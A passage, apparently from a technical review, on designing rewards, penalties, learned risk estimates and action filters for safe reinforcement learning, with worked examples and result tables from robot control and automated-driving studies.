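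Hazra and colleagues compared their method with eight other safe methods on three sets of simulated robot tasks. It had the fewest violations overall on two of the sets and slightly more than the best method on the third. Some of the other methods earned more reward, but often by exceeding the cost limit. The results depended on a, the largest possible bonus (which the paper calls α, although it isn't a risk limit). On two running robots, a = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations, while a = 0.5 kept the cost within the limit. Raising a above 0.5 made little difference.

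Even with a gradual start, the designer must choose how heavy the penalty should be. The method's guarantee requires this weight to be at least a number that depends on the best permitted policy, which the designer doesn't know before training.

### Calculating the penalty from the task

In some tasks the designer can work out the minimum penalty. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that must reach a goal at low running cost, such as fuel, without breaking a limit on the way. Movement is free of noise, rewards are undiscounted, and an episode ends at the goal, at the first violation or when time runs out. The paper proves that, if the goal is worth 1, it is enough for the violation penalty to be more than 1 and for the running costs to total less than 1 on every trip that respects the limits. Every successful trip then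 has a positive total reward, and no trip with a violation does, even if the agent reaches the goal on the same step as the violation.

The penalty can be this small because reaching the goal is the only way to earn anything. Adding the sign rule would break the argument, since the vacuum cleaner could collect up to +20 in an episode without docking. Ni and colleagues also need to know the highest cost of a trip, which they measure by first training agents on a simpler version of the task, reaching the goal as fast as possible. In simulations with several agents, more trips met the constraints under their reward than under the original.

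With noise, even the best policy may sometimes fail. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) therefore look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy also the least likely to fail, whatever the task rewards are. They call this the *Minmax penalty*. They prove that calculating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as problems grow, but they can bound it.

The bounds use two properties of the task. The *diameter* D is the longest an episode can be expected to last. *Controllability*, K here, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of ending safely. Switching to a safer policy can cost the agent at most (r_max − r_min) × D in task reward, and it lowers the chance of paying the penalty by at least K. The switch is therefore worthwhile if the penalty is greater than

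(r_max − r_min) × D / K

For a vacuum cleaner with rewards between −1 and 1 and episodes of up to 20 steps, this comes to 400 if K is 0.1 and 4,000 if K is 0.01. These are safe upper estimates, and the smallest sufficient penalty may be much lower.

In practice the agent estimates the penalty from its own predictions of future reward. The researchers tested this on a grid with a pool of lava, varying how often the agent slipped. When it never slipped, it learned a relatively small penalty and still avoided the lava. As the chance of slipping rose towards 0.5, it learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. Failures still became more common, because the agent started right beside the lava.

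In another experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards. Two standard constrained methods, with their cost limit set to 0, earned high returns but still failed relatively often. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered returns. The penalty is the same for all unsafe endings, so breaking a vase would count as much as injuring a person.

A follow-up by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, reduces the calculation to one subtraction. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty for an unsafe transition. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. In the paper's experiments, agents learned safe policies in complex simulated control tasks.

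With the sign rule's rewards and γ = 0.99, state values before any penalty lie between −100 and +100, so the difference between the highest and lowest estimates can reach 200. A single penalty of 200 would satisfy the bound of Thomas and colleagues for any H up to 40. But a new agent's estimates are usually close together, so the penalty is likely to be small early in training, when the agent makes most of its mistakes. Later the penalty could grow larger than necessary, because a state from which failure is certain has a value close to minus the penalty. A larger penalty therefore lowers the lowest estimate, which raises the penalty again.

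## Learned risk estimates compared with a threshold

The glucose studies calculated risk with a formula, but many tasks have none. For example, there is no formula for how close a four-legged robot is to falling, although it is easy to see when it has fallen. In such tasks, the agent can learn a risk measure from a signal that is 1 in a failed state and 0 otherwise.

A designer can use a threshold on this learned risk in three ways. The threshold can set the sign of the reward, as in the sign rule. It can define an unsafe region where the agent receives a penalty or the episode stops. It can also filter actions, blocking or replacing any whose estimated risk is above the threshold. Errors in the estimate matter in all three cases.

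### Learning risk from failures

The usual tool is a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the chance of a future failure if the agent takes action a in state s. *Learning to be Safe* trains its critic towards these values:

Q(s, a) = 1, if s is a failed state

Q(s, a) = γ_safe × expected Q(s′, a′), otherwise

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A failure raises the estimate for the step before it, then for earlier steps in turn. The discount factor γ_safe limits how far back this effect reaches.

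Q is a discounted probability of failure, so a failure counts for less the further away it is. The paper used a discount factor γ_safe of 0.65 or 0.7, depending on the task. At 0.65, a certain failure counts as 0.27 if it is three steps away and just under 0.05 if it is seven steps away. A certain failure therefore exceeds a limit of 0.2 when it is up to three steps away, and a limit of 0.05 when it is up to six steps away.

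In the paper's lava experiment, the worked example above, a simulated "drunk spider" crossed the narrow bridge between the pits at a limit of 0.2 and went round them at 0.05. The true chance of a fall can be well above these limits, because a 50 per cent chance of falling five steps from now counts as only 0.06. A limit of 0.2 can therefore allow more than one fall in five runs, and a limit of 0.05 more than one in twenty. Lowering the limit makes the agent look further ahead as well as accept less risk.

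The agent first trains its critic in a practice task where failures do little harm. It picks actions just under the limit because they reveal most about where the boundary lies. If the critic learns from data collected by a reckless early policy, it can rate a cautious action as dangerous because of what the agent did next. The researchers therefore trained the critic on recent runs with the filter on. The filtered agent was still overcautious when it had to turn a cube with a simulated robot hand. It dropped the cube less often than an unfiltered agent but performed the task less well.

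A classifier can do a similar job. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, wanted to stop agents from forgetting rare catastrophes, as the Pong agent in the previous section did. Their agent permanently stores the last few states before each catastrophe. A second network learns to tell these danger states from safe ones, and the agent loses λ times the network's output at each step. If the agent stores too few states per catastrophe, the warning comes only when the agent can no longer avoid the catastrophe.

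Half of the network's training examples are danger states, however rare danger really is. If one state in a hundred is dangerous, this sampling multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.01. Applying a threshold of α = 0.5 to the output would therefore limit the true probability to 0.01.

Lipton and colleagues also bound the policy bias. If the best policy for the original task spends a share ε of its time in danger states, the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε in average reward. The same argument applies to the sign rule in a task that never ends, where the rule amounts to a penalty of 2w per violation, so the loss is at most 2wε. This bound is useful only if the best policy rarely crosses the risk limit, which becomes less likely as α falls. The argument fails for the sign rule if the agent can influence when an episode ends.

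### A penalty derived from a threshold

A state just before a crash is clearly risky, but it is hard to prove that a state is safe, since a failure might have come later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* therefore compares state-action pairs from runs that ended in failure with pairs from all runs. If the classifier's output is F, the risk is

p = F / (1 − F)

The paper restricts F to between 0 and 0.5, which keeps p between 0 and 1. For example, F = 1/3 means a risk of p = 0.5. The conversion magnifies errors when the risk is high. Near p = 0.9, a small error in F becomes an error about 3.6 times as large in p.

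The agent's reward is r − λp, where r is the task reward. A separate threshold η marks the unsafe region, and a training episode stops once the predicted risk exceeds η. The experiments set η to 0.9. A higher η allows longer exploration but leaves less margin before a real failure.

The paper also uses η to derive how large λ must be. Suppose a run fails after H steps and its risk rises in a straight line from p₀ to 1. It enters the unsafe region after about T = H(η − p₀)/(1 − p₀) steps. The derivation ignores all penalties before that point and counts each later one as λη, the least it can be. It then requires the best possible failing run, with the maximum reward at every step, to be worth less than the worst possible safe run, with the minimum reward and no penalties:

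λ > (1 − γᴴ)(r_max − r_min) / [ηγᵀ(1 − γᴴ⁻ᵀ)]

With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and p₀ = 0, the bound is 23.3 at η = 0.9, 8.2 at η = 0.5 and 22.3 at η = 0.1. It is high at 0.9 because only one step's penalty is counted, and at 0.1 because each of the nine steps counted contributes only a tenth of λ. Since η does not appear in the reward, these differences come from the method of proof. Adding up the actual penalties under the same straight-line assumption shows that any λ above about 4.5 is enough.

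This bound relies on penalties shortly before a failure, rather than after it as in the bound of Thomas and colleagues. In training, however, the episode stops when the risk reaches η, so the agent never experiences most of the penalties in the derivation. A large λ can also create termination bias. With λ = 23.3 and a task reward of 1, every step with a risk above 0.043 has a negative reward. The agent could then gain by crossing η to end the episode, unless the learning algorithm treats the stop as a truncation.

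On the four simulated robots that Thomas and colleagues had used, the method did slightly worse than theirs on two and better on the other two, without needing a model of how the robot moves. Both methods earned much more reward than two standard constrained methods and caused far fewer violations.

### What estimation error does to the sign

Suppose the estimated risk equals the true risk ρ plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The estimate is at or below the limit with probability Φ((α − ρ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sign rule then gives +1, and otherwise it gives −1, so the expected reward is

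2Φ((α − ρ)/σ) − 1

With ρ = 0.45, α = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the agent is half a standard deviation inside the limit. The sign is right about 69 per cent of the time, and the mean reward is 0.38 instead of 1. The table gives other values for the same α and σ.

| True risk | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of +1 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 30.9% | 2.3% | under 0.01% |
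| Mean reward | +0.95 | +0.38 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.95 | −1.00 |

Noise in the risk estimate turns the jump in average reward at the limit into a slope. A risk of 0.55 now earns more on average than a risk of 0.70, so the average reward reflects some information about severity within about two standard deviations of the limit, but it is still flat beyond that range.

The averaging works only if each visit has a new error. A trained network gives the same estimate, with the same error, whenever it receives the same input, so the agent can learn where the estimate is too low. Suppose ten actions all have a true risk of 0.55 and the network's errors on them are independent. The chance that at least one of them earns +1 is 97.5 per cent, and an agent that tries all ten will settle on an action the network has misjudged. A filter would also let the misjudged action through.

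Random error affects graded penalties less. The linear penalty keeps the right mean because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. When the true risk is exactly at the limit, the hinge penalty averages 0.04 instead of 0 because only overestimates add to it.

A constant error in the risk estimate has the same effect as changing α. If the estimate is always too high by b, the test ρ + b ≤ α is the same as ρ ≤ α − b. In the worked example, a sensor that reads 0.2 too high turns a limit of 0.5 into one of 0.3. The vacuum cleaner then switches from route B to route C, which has the highest peak risk, even though the error is on the cautious side.

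Some designers introduce such an error on purpose. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train their critic to overestimate the chance of failure. Their upper bound on the failure probability subtracts Δ/(1 − γ) from the permitted rate, where Δ is the average overestimate. At γ = 0.99, an average overestimate of 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.1.

After each round of training, the method also recalculates the limit for single actions by subtracting the last round's failure rate from the permitted rate and multiplying the result by (1 − γ). If the agent failed more often than permitted, the limit becomes negative and no action can pass, so the agent takes the least risky of up to 100 candidates. In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods. It can't eliminate them, because the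 agent must fail a few times to learn what is dangerous.

An agent can be too cautious. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) gives its agent a fear-based reward and likens the effect of a low fear threshold to generalised anxiety disorder.

### Filtering actions by predicted risk

The sign rule uses one comparison both to rank actions and to enforce a limit. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. The method subtracts λ times the predicted risk from the reward, so the penalty grows with the predicted risk. The agent may take only actions whose predicted risk is within a limit of 0.25. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

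To choose among the actions that pass, the agent uses five networks that each estimate an action's value. It combines the highest and lowest estimates as

(1 − risk) × highest + risk × lowest

If the estimates range from 4 to 10, an action with a risk of 0.05 has a value of 9.7 and one with a risk of 0.2 has a value of 8.8. An action just under the limit therefore ranks below an equally promising but safer one.

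On virtual adults with diabetes, this agent kept glucose in range 82.0 per cent of the time, against 77.3 per cent for PPO without the filter. But glucose was also below 70 mg/dL more often, at 4.2 per cent of the time against 2.2 per cent. In adolescents both measures improved. In one navigation task the average safety cost fell from 110 to 37, and the reward fell from 11.4 to 5.4.

Liu and colleagues checked the predictions by recalculating each risk from the glucose reading that followed. The two values fell on the same side of 0.25 on 98.12 per cent of steps. This tests how well the network predicts the output of their own risk formula, but not whether the formula captures clinical danger. The predicted risk was above 0.25 on 47.6 per cent of steps. Only the action taken has an observed result, so the figure suggests that on nearly half the steps no action was within the threshold and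 the agent used the fallback.

Estimation error provably loosens the limit. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the true risk, an action that passes with an estimated risk of 0.25 could have a true risk of 0.30.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) use a simulated robot arm that reaches for targets while avoiding orbiting objects, thrown balls or a person's moving arms. They first train a backup policy that only evades collisions, using rewards that are never negative to prevent termination bias. A network then predicts the chance of a collision within about two seconds if the arm takes the proposed action and the backup policy takes over afterwards. If the predicted risk is over a limit, the backup policy's action replaces the proposed one. A limit such as 0.25 is hard to interpret if the network's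 outputs are not true probabilities. They instead choose the limit by how many actions are replaced.

In each experiment, the threshold was fixed so that the filter replaced a chosen share of actions at the start of training. The table gives results for a network that estimates risk from the current state and proposed action together.

| Obstacles | Replaced at start | Replaced after training | Targets per second | Average time to collision |
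|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting objects | 14.0% | 9.1% | 1.01 | 423 s |
| Orbiting objects | 16.5% | 10.0% | 0.93 | 428 s |
| Thrown balls | 15.0% | 18.2% | 0.70 | 69 s |
| Thrown balls | 30.0% | 29.4% | 0.52 | 89 s |
| Person | 6.5% | 10.0% | 0.79 | 96 s |
| Person | 7.5% | 16.3% | 0.49 | 191 s |

A stricter limit reduced the number of targets reached and lengthened the time before a collision. The effect was largest beside a person, where replacing one more percentage point of actions at the start of training doubled the time before a collision and cut the targets reached by 38 per cent. The share of replaced actions changed as the arm learned, because a trained arm visits different states from an untrained one. This method therefore sets the strictness only for the initial policy.

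How often the system checks the risk also affects performance. *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) checks it repeatedly during each movement instead of once beforehand. In simulation, a robot arm learned to feel its way through a maze, where a contact force above 30 newtons counted as a violation. Over 500 training episodes, the arm averaged 81.6 successes and 165.6 violations, compared with 10.5 successes and 271.1 violations with the same limit but only one check per movement.

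A single limit can also make a robot switch rapidly between its normal and its safe behaviour. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses two limits instead. The safety policy takes control when the risk of its own action rises above one limit, and the task policy regains control when the risk of its own action falls below the other.

### What a filter avoids and what it costs

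A filter adds nothing to the reward, so it gives the agent no bonus for waiting and no penalty for a longer route. Suppose the vacuum cleaner receives only its docking reward, and a filter blocks every route whose highest risk exceeds α. At α = 0.5, only route B passes, and the vacuum cleaner gains nothing by waiting first. At α = 0.3, no route passes, so it stays where it is.

This works only if the filter looks more than one step ahead. Otherwise, the first three steps of route C pass at α = 0.3, and the robot ends up in front of the top step, where the risk is 1.0. If it can't turn back, no action passes, and a fallback to the least risky action sends it across.

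*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance. Such a filter blocks an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The agent must start inside that set, and it learns as if the filter were part of its environment. The best policy it can learn this way earns as much reward as the best safe policy, provided the same filter is used when the policy is run. In the paper's simulated tests, filtered agents committed no safety violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

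Comparing a learned risk estimate with a threshold does not meet these conditions, because errors in the estimate will block some safe actions and allow some unsafe ones. The theorem also requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. If random noise could tip the spider into the lava, a perfect filter would always keep it off the bridge, whereas a limit of 0.2 lets the designer accept some risk.

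Filters have an advantage during training because a penalty affects the agent's behaviour only after the agent has learned from it. *Learning to be Safe* compared its filter with several other methods, including one that subtracts the critic's risk estimate from the learning signal, as Geibel and Wysotzki did. In the spider task, all the methods learned a good policy, but only the filter kept the agent safe during training, with a fall rate of about 1 per cent.

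A filter alone still encourages the agent to choose actions with risks just under the limit. With a limit of 0.25, the filter treats risks of 0.01 and 0.24 alike, so the agent will choose the riskier action if its reward is slightly higher. The graded penalty in Liu and colleagues' method discourages this, but the designer then has to choose the penalty's weight as well as the limit.

The agent also comes to depend on the filter. It may keep proposing a dangerous action whose consequences it has never experienced, and it would then take that action if the filter were removed after training. *Learning to be Safe* therefore adds an adjustable penalty on the risk of the actions the policy proposes, so the agent learns to propose actions that pass the filter.

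## Automated driving: rewards that penalise risk before a collision

A driving simulator provides the exact position and speed of every car, so researchers can calculate risk directly instead of learning it from failures. Many driving rewards have nevertheless penalised only collisions.

A collision penalty gives a new agent little to learn from. Most steps bring no information about safety, and the penalty arrives only at the end of the episode, which may be several seconds after the mistake that led to it. *BAP-SRL* (2026), which studies cars at intersections, therefore adds costs that rise before a collision. Agents in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which also uses early signals, learned to drive safely even with the collision penalty set to zero. Their ordinary rewards were never negative, so they still lost any future rewards when a collision ended the episode.

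A collision penalty can also be too small compared with the total penalty for waiting. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, give the example of a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but an agent that loses a little reward on every step without progress can do better by hitting the obstacle and ending the episode, an effect called termination bias. Raising the collision penalty can fix this case, but the agent still gets no signal about the risky manoeuvres that lead up to a collision.

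### Time to collision and safety ellipses

*Time to collision* is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. A car that is 20 metres behind another and 5 m/s faster has a time to collision of 4 seconds. A lower value means more danger, so the limit is a minimum, and a stricter designer sets it higher.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, use the limit as a plain threshold. The agent loses 0.1 on every 0.1-second step in which its time to collision with the car in front is under the limit. They trained one network with limits drawn at random between 0 and 10 seconds and gave it the current limit as an input, so they could choose a driving style after training. Their aggressive, normal and cautious drivers have limits of 1, 3 and 8 seconds, and their rewards also differ in other ways. When they removed only the limit from the normal driver,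 its at-fault collision rate rose from 3.7 to 4.8 per cent and its mean speed from 8.95 to 9.69 m/s. Cutting the collision penalty to a tenth of its value had about the same effect on collisions.

This penalty is the negative half of the sign rule. The agent gets no bonus for staying safe, so it has no reason to dawdle, but it receives the same penalty for a time to collision of 0.3 seconds as for one of 2.9 seconds. The penalty must also be small relative to the collision penalty, because a collision ends the episode. For the normal driver at 9 m/s, the collision penalty is 3.9, the same as the total for 39 steps below the time-to-collision limit. Without discounting, an agent that expected to spend more than about four seconds below the limit would lose less reward by crashing, although it can usually slow down instead.

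The same reward has a flat penalty for speeding. Halving the speed limit lowered the normal driver's mean speed by 2.2 m/s but raised uncomfortable manoeuvres from 0.6 to 4.8 per episode. Distelzweig and colleagues think the agent was braking more often to stay within the limit.

Other researchers increase the penalty gradually as the time to collision falls. *How to Brake?* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve with no cut-off. The penalty is 0.05 at three times a chosen reference time, 0.27 at the reference time and 0.5 at a time to collision of zero. Abouelazm and colleagues use a curved hinge penalty with a cap. It starts at a time to collision of 7 seconds and rises to 0.30 at 3.5 seconds, 0.70 at 1.4 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less.

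Time to collision has a blind spot. A car that follows two metres behind another at exactly the same speed has an infinite time to collision, since the gap isn't closing. A *safety ellipse* measures the gap itself, both lengthwise and sideways. In the version of Abouelazm and colleagues,

risk = [(gₓ/rₓ)^a + (g_y/r_y)^b + 1]^(−4)

where gₓ and g_y are the gaps between the two vehicles in each direction, rₓ and r_y are the desired gaps, and the exponents a and b are 2 or 4, depending on how the vehicles meet. For a car directly behind another, with a desired gap of 2 metres, the risk is 1 at contact, 0.78 at 1 metre, 0.06 at 2 metres and under 0.001 at 3 metres. (The printed formula works only if a negative gap counts as zero. A car directly behind another overlaps it sideways, and squaring that negative gap would make the risk almost vanish.)

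A second ellipse adapts the desired gap to speed. The gap is calculated for the case where the car in front brakes as hard as possible while the agent accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. At 6 m/s, the agent should keep about 7.4 metres behind a car moving at the same speed and 9.7 metres from a stationary obstacle. The time-to-collision penalty replaces this ellipse for vehicles on crossing paths. The risk term averages the fixed and speed-dependent parts, and counts only the most dangerous vehicle nearby.

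### Crossing an intersection with hidden traffic

In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) tested a risk-based reward on a simulated car at a junction without traffic lights, where an obstacle hides part of the road. Twice a second, the agent chooses to stop, drive at 1 m/s or drive at 5 m/s. For each crossing lane, its input includes an imaginary car at the edge of the visible stretch, travelling at the speed limit.

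With respect to another car, the agent is safe if it can still stop before their paths cross, or if it can clear the crossing before the other car arrives. Let t be the time to spare in the second case, assuming that both cars accelerate as hard as they can. The risk reward is then

−1, if t is below 0.1 seconds

−((3 − t)/2.9)², if t is between 0.1 and 3 seconds

0, if t is above 3 seconds

With 1.5 seconds to spare, the risk reward is −0.27. The stopping condition has the same shape but uses metres. It gives −1 if the car could only stop within 3.1 metres of the crossing point and 0 if it could stop before the stop line. For each other car, the agent gets the better of its two scores, and the worst result over all cars becomes the risk reward. (The printed formula for t subtracts the two times in the wrong order, so clearing the crossing sooner would count as more dangerous.) The total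 is

0.8 × risk reward + 0.2 × speed/(5 m/s)

This risk reward has two limits with a graded band between them, so it isn't a true threshold rule. It is never positive, and it is flat only outside the band, so having 0.05 seconds to spare gets the same risk reward as being certain to arrive too late.

The weights also create another, implicit limit. At full speed, the speed reward of 0.2 exceeds the risk penalty as long as t is above 1.55 seconds. On any single step, the agent therefore earns more by driving at full speed with t at 1.6 seconds than by standing still with no risk.

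The undiscounted total of the speed reward depends only on the distance covered, so it doesn't encourage the agent to prolong the trip. If the agent receives a reward at each decision, driving 50 metres earns a total of 4 at either 5 m/s or 1 m/s. With the paper's discount factor γ of 0.99, the same distance earns about 3.6 at 5 m/s and 2.5 at 1 m/s, so the agent does better by driving fast when it is safe.

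Kamran and colleagues compared this risk-aware agent with one that got +1 for crossing, −2 for a collision and a negligible penalty per step. They chart success rates and speeds but give no exact figures for collisions or delay. Both agents reached high success rates in training, but the collision-only agent learned less steadily. It tended to drive fast towards a hidden road and then stop abruptly, whereas the risk-aware agent more often crept forward. The risk-aware agent also succeeded more often in four harder tests, with dense traffic, severe occlusion, noisy speed measurements or a sensor range of 40 metres instead of 70. However, only the risk-aware agent was rewarded for speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the risk term.

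The third competitor was a hand-written rule that did use a strict threshold. It chose the fastest speed with no predicted risk, and stopped if there was none. With a sensor range of 40 metres, every speed above zero carried some predicted risk, so the car failed to cross. The risk-aware agent crossed at every sensor range tested because it could accept a small risk to make progress.

### Adding a risk term at busy intersections

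Abouelazm and colleagues ranked the parts of their reward by importance. Progress along the route and the risk term each have a weight of 1, driving style (speed and lane position) 0.25, and comfort about 0.06. The reward for reaching the goal is up to 50. The penalty is 1 per step for breaking a traffic rule, 50 for leaving the road, and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed. There is no penalty for running out of time, because a car at a junction may have good reason to wait.

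They trained agents at seven junctions without traffic lights and tested them at three others. The table compares the full reward with the same reward minus the risk term. A density of 1.0 means the junction holds the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles.

| Traffic density | Risk term | Success | Collision | Left the road | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 3.26 m/s |
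| 0.5 | Yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 3.47 m/s |
| 0.75 | No | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 3.13 m/s |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 3.11 m/s |
| 1.0 | No | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 2.91 m/s |
| 1.0 | Yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 2.78 m/s |

The risk term cut collisions by 21 percentage points on average, with little change in speed. But cars also left the road more often, which cancelled about half of the gain in the densest traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. The relative size of the penalties may explain why more cars left the road. The reward subtracts up to 1 per step for coming close to another vehicle but only 0.125 for drifting a full lane width off centre, so an agent that swerves away from traffic receives little penalty before it reaches the edge.

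A collision rate of 39 per cent is also far too high for real use. Leng, Yu and colleagues argue in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that adding risk measures to the objective or the reward is only partly effective, and that violations become more common in complicated traffic. They instead train a safety critic and apply the limit to its estimate. If the estimate for the agent's proposed action exceeds the limit, the method adjusts the action in small steps until the estimate is low enough or it reaches the maximum number of steps.

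### What published driving rewards imply

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* audited 19 papers that trained driving agents. At least 13 of them used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for keeping to the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Such rules of thumb can backfire, since a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The audit examined ten of the papers closely. Eight of those used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or offered the kind of guarantee that potential-based shaping provides.

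Two of the nine rewards passed the audit's comparison of a crash with staying parked, mentioned in the worked example. A stricter test caught those two as well. It looks for the probability of success p at which the reward makes a risky trip exactly as good as staying parked:

return when parked = p × return for a successful trip + (1 − p) × return for a crash halfway

The distance driven per collision at that point is

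(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

where the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. The collision-only reward in the intersection study gives about 0 for staying put, 1 for crossing and −2 for a collision. Ignoring discounting, p is 2/3, so the agent would rather drive than wait even if it crashed once every 2.5 trips.

None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would approve of a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

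A realistic safety standard requires a very large collision penalty. If the reward for a one-kilometre trip is 1 and the designer wants at least 100,000 kilometres between collisions, the penalty has to be about 100,000. With a penalty that large, an agent that has barely learned to steer would learn not to drive at all. The audit suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

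Designers usually choose reward weights by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process to the auditors had adjusted the reward until the agent drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training length used during tuning.

### Cars that follow, wait or stay parked

Shaping can also make an agent too cautious. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, warn that combining a reward for staying near the centre of the lane with safety rewards can leave an agent persistently following other vehicles at low speed. They call this a local optimum, meaning small changes to the policy don't improve it, even though a very different policy would perform better.

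Under the sign rule, staying behind a slow vehicle may be the optimal policy. Suppose a car earns +1 per step behind a slow lorry, and overtaking would put it over the risk limit for 30 steps. Each of those steps earns −1 instead of +1, so overtaking reduces the car's total reward by 60. If the higher speed afterwards is worth an extra 0.1 per step, the car needs 600 steps to recover the loss, which is a minute at ten steps per second. If the trip ends sooner, the car earns more by staying behind the lorry.

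*SceneFactory* (2026) subtracts a small amount from the reward whenever the car's speed is below 1 m/s, so that the agent doesn't learn to stop and wait. That penalty wouldn't affect a car crawling behind a lorry at 5 m/s. Other rewards can encourage stopping. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the terms in use, a small bonus for each step without a collision, which an agent would also receive while parked.

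*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some agents trained with a popular reward called Roach learned to sit through green lights and wait for the next red. Roach rewards a car for matching an ideal speed set by hand-written rules. At a red light that speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward, and lights in the simulator are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Many agents eventually stopped waiting through green lights, but the trained agents still slowed down when approaching one.

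The replacement reward gives the agent credit for the share of the route completed on each step, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode. Before these reductions, the whole route totals 100 however long the trip takes, so waiting adds no reward. With batches of 256 steps per learning update, the agent trained on the new reward had a driving score of 21, against 34 for the Roach agent. With batches of 1,024, it scored 38, while the Roach agent fell to 2 because on many routes it had learned not to drive.

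Another advantage of multiplying over subtracting a risk penalty is that the reward for progress stays positive. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) keeps its multiplying factors at 0.1 or above, so poor driving reduces this reward but never removes it. The paper still subtracts separate penalties when the car is close to a collision or to leaving the road.

### Layered rewards

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, keep a strict limit but grade the driving on both sides of it. Their model looks at a camera image and plans the car's path for the next four seconds, and a simulator then checks the path. F is 1 if the car causes no collision, stays on the drivable area and keeps an acceptable time to collision, and 0 otherwise. S is a safety score from 0 to 1, which rises with the safety margins and is higher the later any violation occurs. P measures progress, also from 0 to 1. The reward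 is

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P

An unsafe path therefore scores S, between 0 and 1, while a safe path scores 2 + 0.5S + 0.25P, between 2 and 2.75. The table applies the formula to four invented paths.

| Path | S | P | Sign rule | Layered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, severe collision | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.20 |
| Late, slight collision | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.80 |
| Safe, with narrow margins | 0.5 | 0.8 | +1 | 2.45 |
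| Safe, with wide margins | 0.9 | 0.8 | +1 | 2.65 |

Every safe path still scores at least 1 higher than every unsafe one, so progress cannot offset a violation. Within each band, the reward also reflects how severe a collision is or how wide the safety margin is. Each path gets a single score over the same four seconds, so prolonging or shortening an episode cannot increase the reward.

The grading matters because the training method, GRPO, samples several paths for the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the sampled paths were all safe or all unsafe, the sign rule would give them identical rewards and the model would learn nothing from that scene.

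Sun and colleagues compared the layered reward with the benchmark's overall score, which combines safety, progress and comfort. Both versions started from the same model.

| Training reward | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Acceptable time to collision | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Overall score | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
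| Layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Training on the overall score increased progress but made collisions and short times to collision slightly more common. The layered reward achieved the same progress and left both as common as they were in the starting model. It also achieved a higher overall score than training on that score directly. The experiment didn't test a bare threshold, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the gap between the bands and how much from the grading inside them.

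The strict ordering applies to individual paths but not to averages over uncertain outcomes. Suppose a cautious plan, with S = 0.8 and P = 0.1, is always safe and scores 2.43. A bolder plan, with S = 0.6 and P = 1 when it goes well, scores 2.55 in that case, but one time in twenty it ends in a violation that scores 0.5. Its average is 2.45, so an agent that maximises expected reward would choose it. To reverse that choice, the designer would have to widen the gap between the bands, and the gap needed depends on how rare a violation has to be.

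## Safety budgets: penalties when accumulated cost passes a limit

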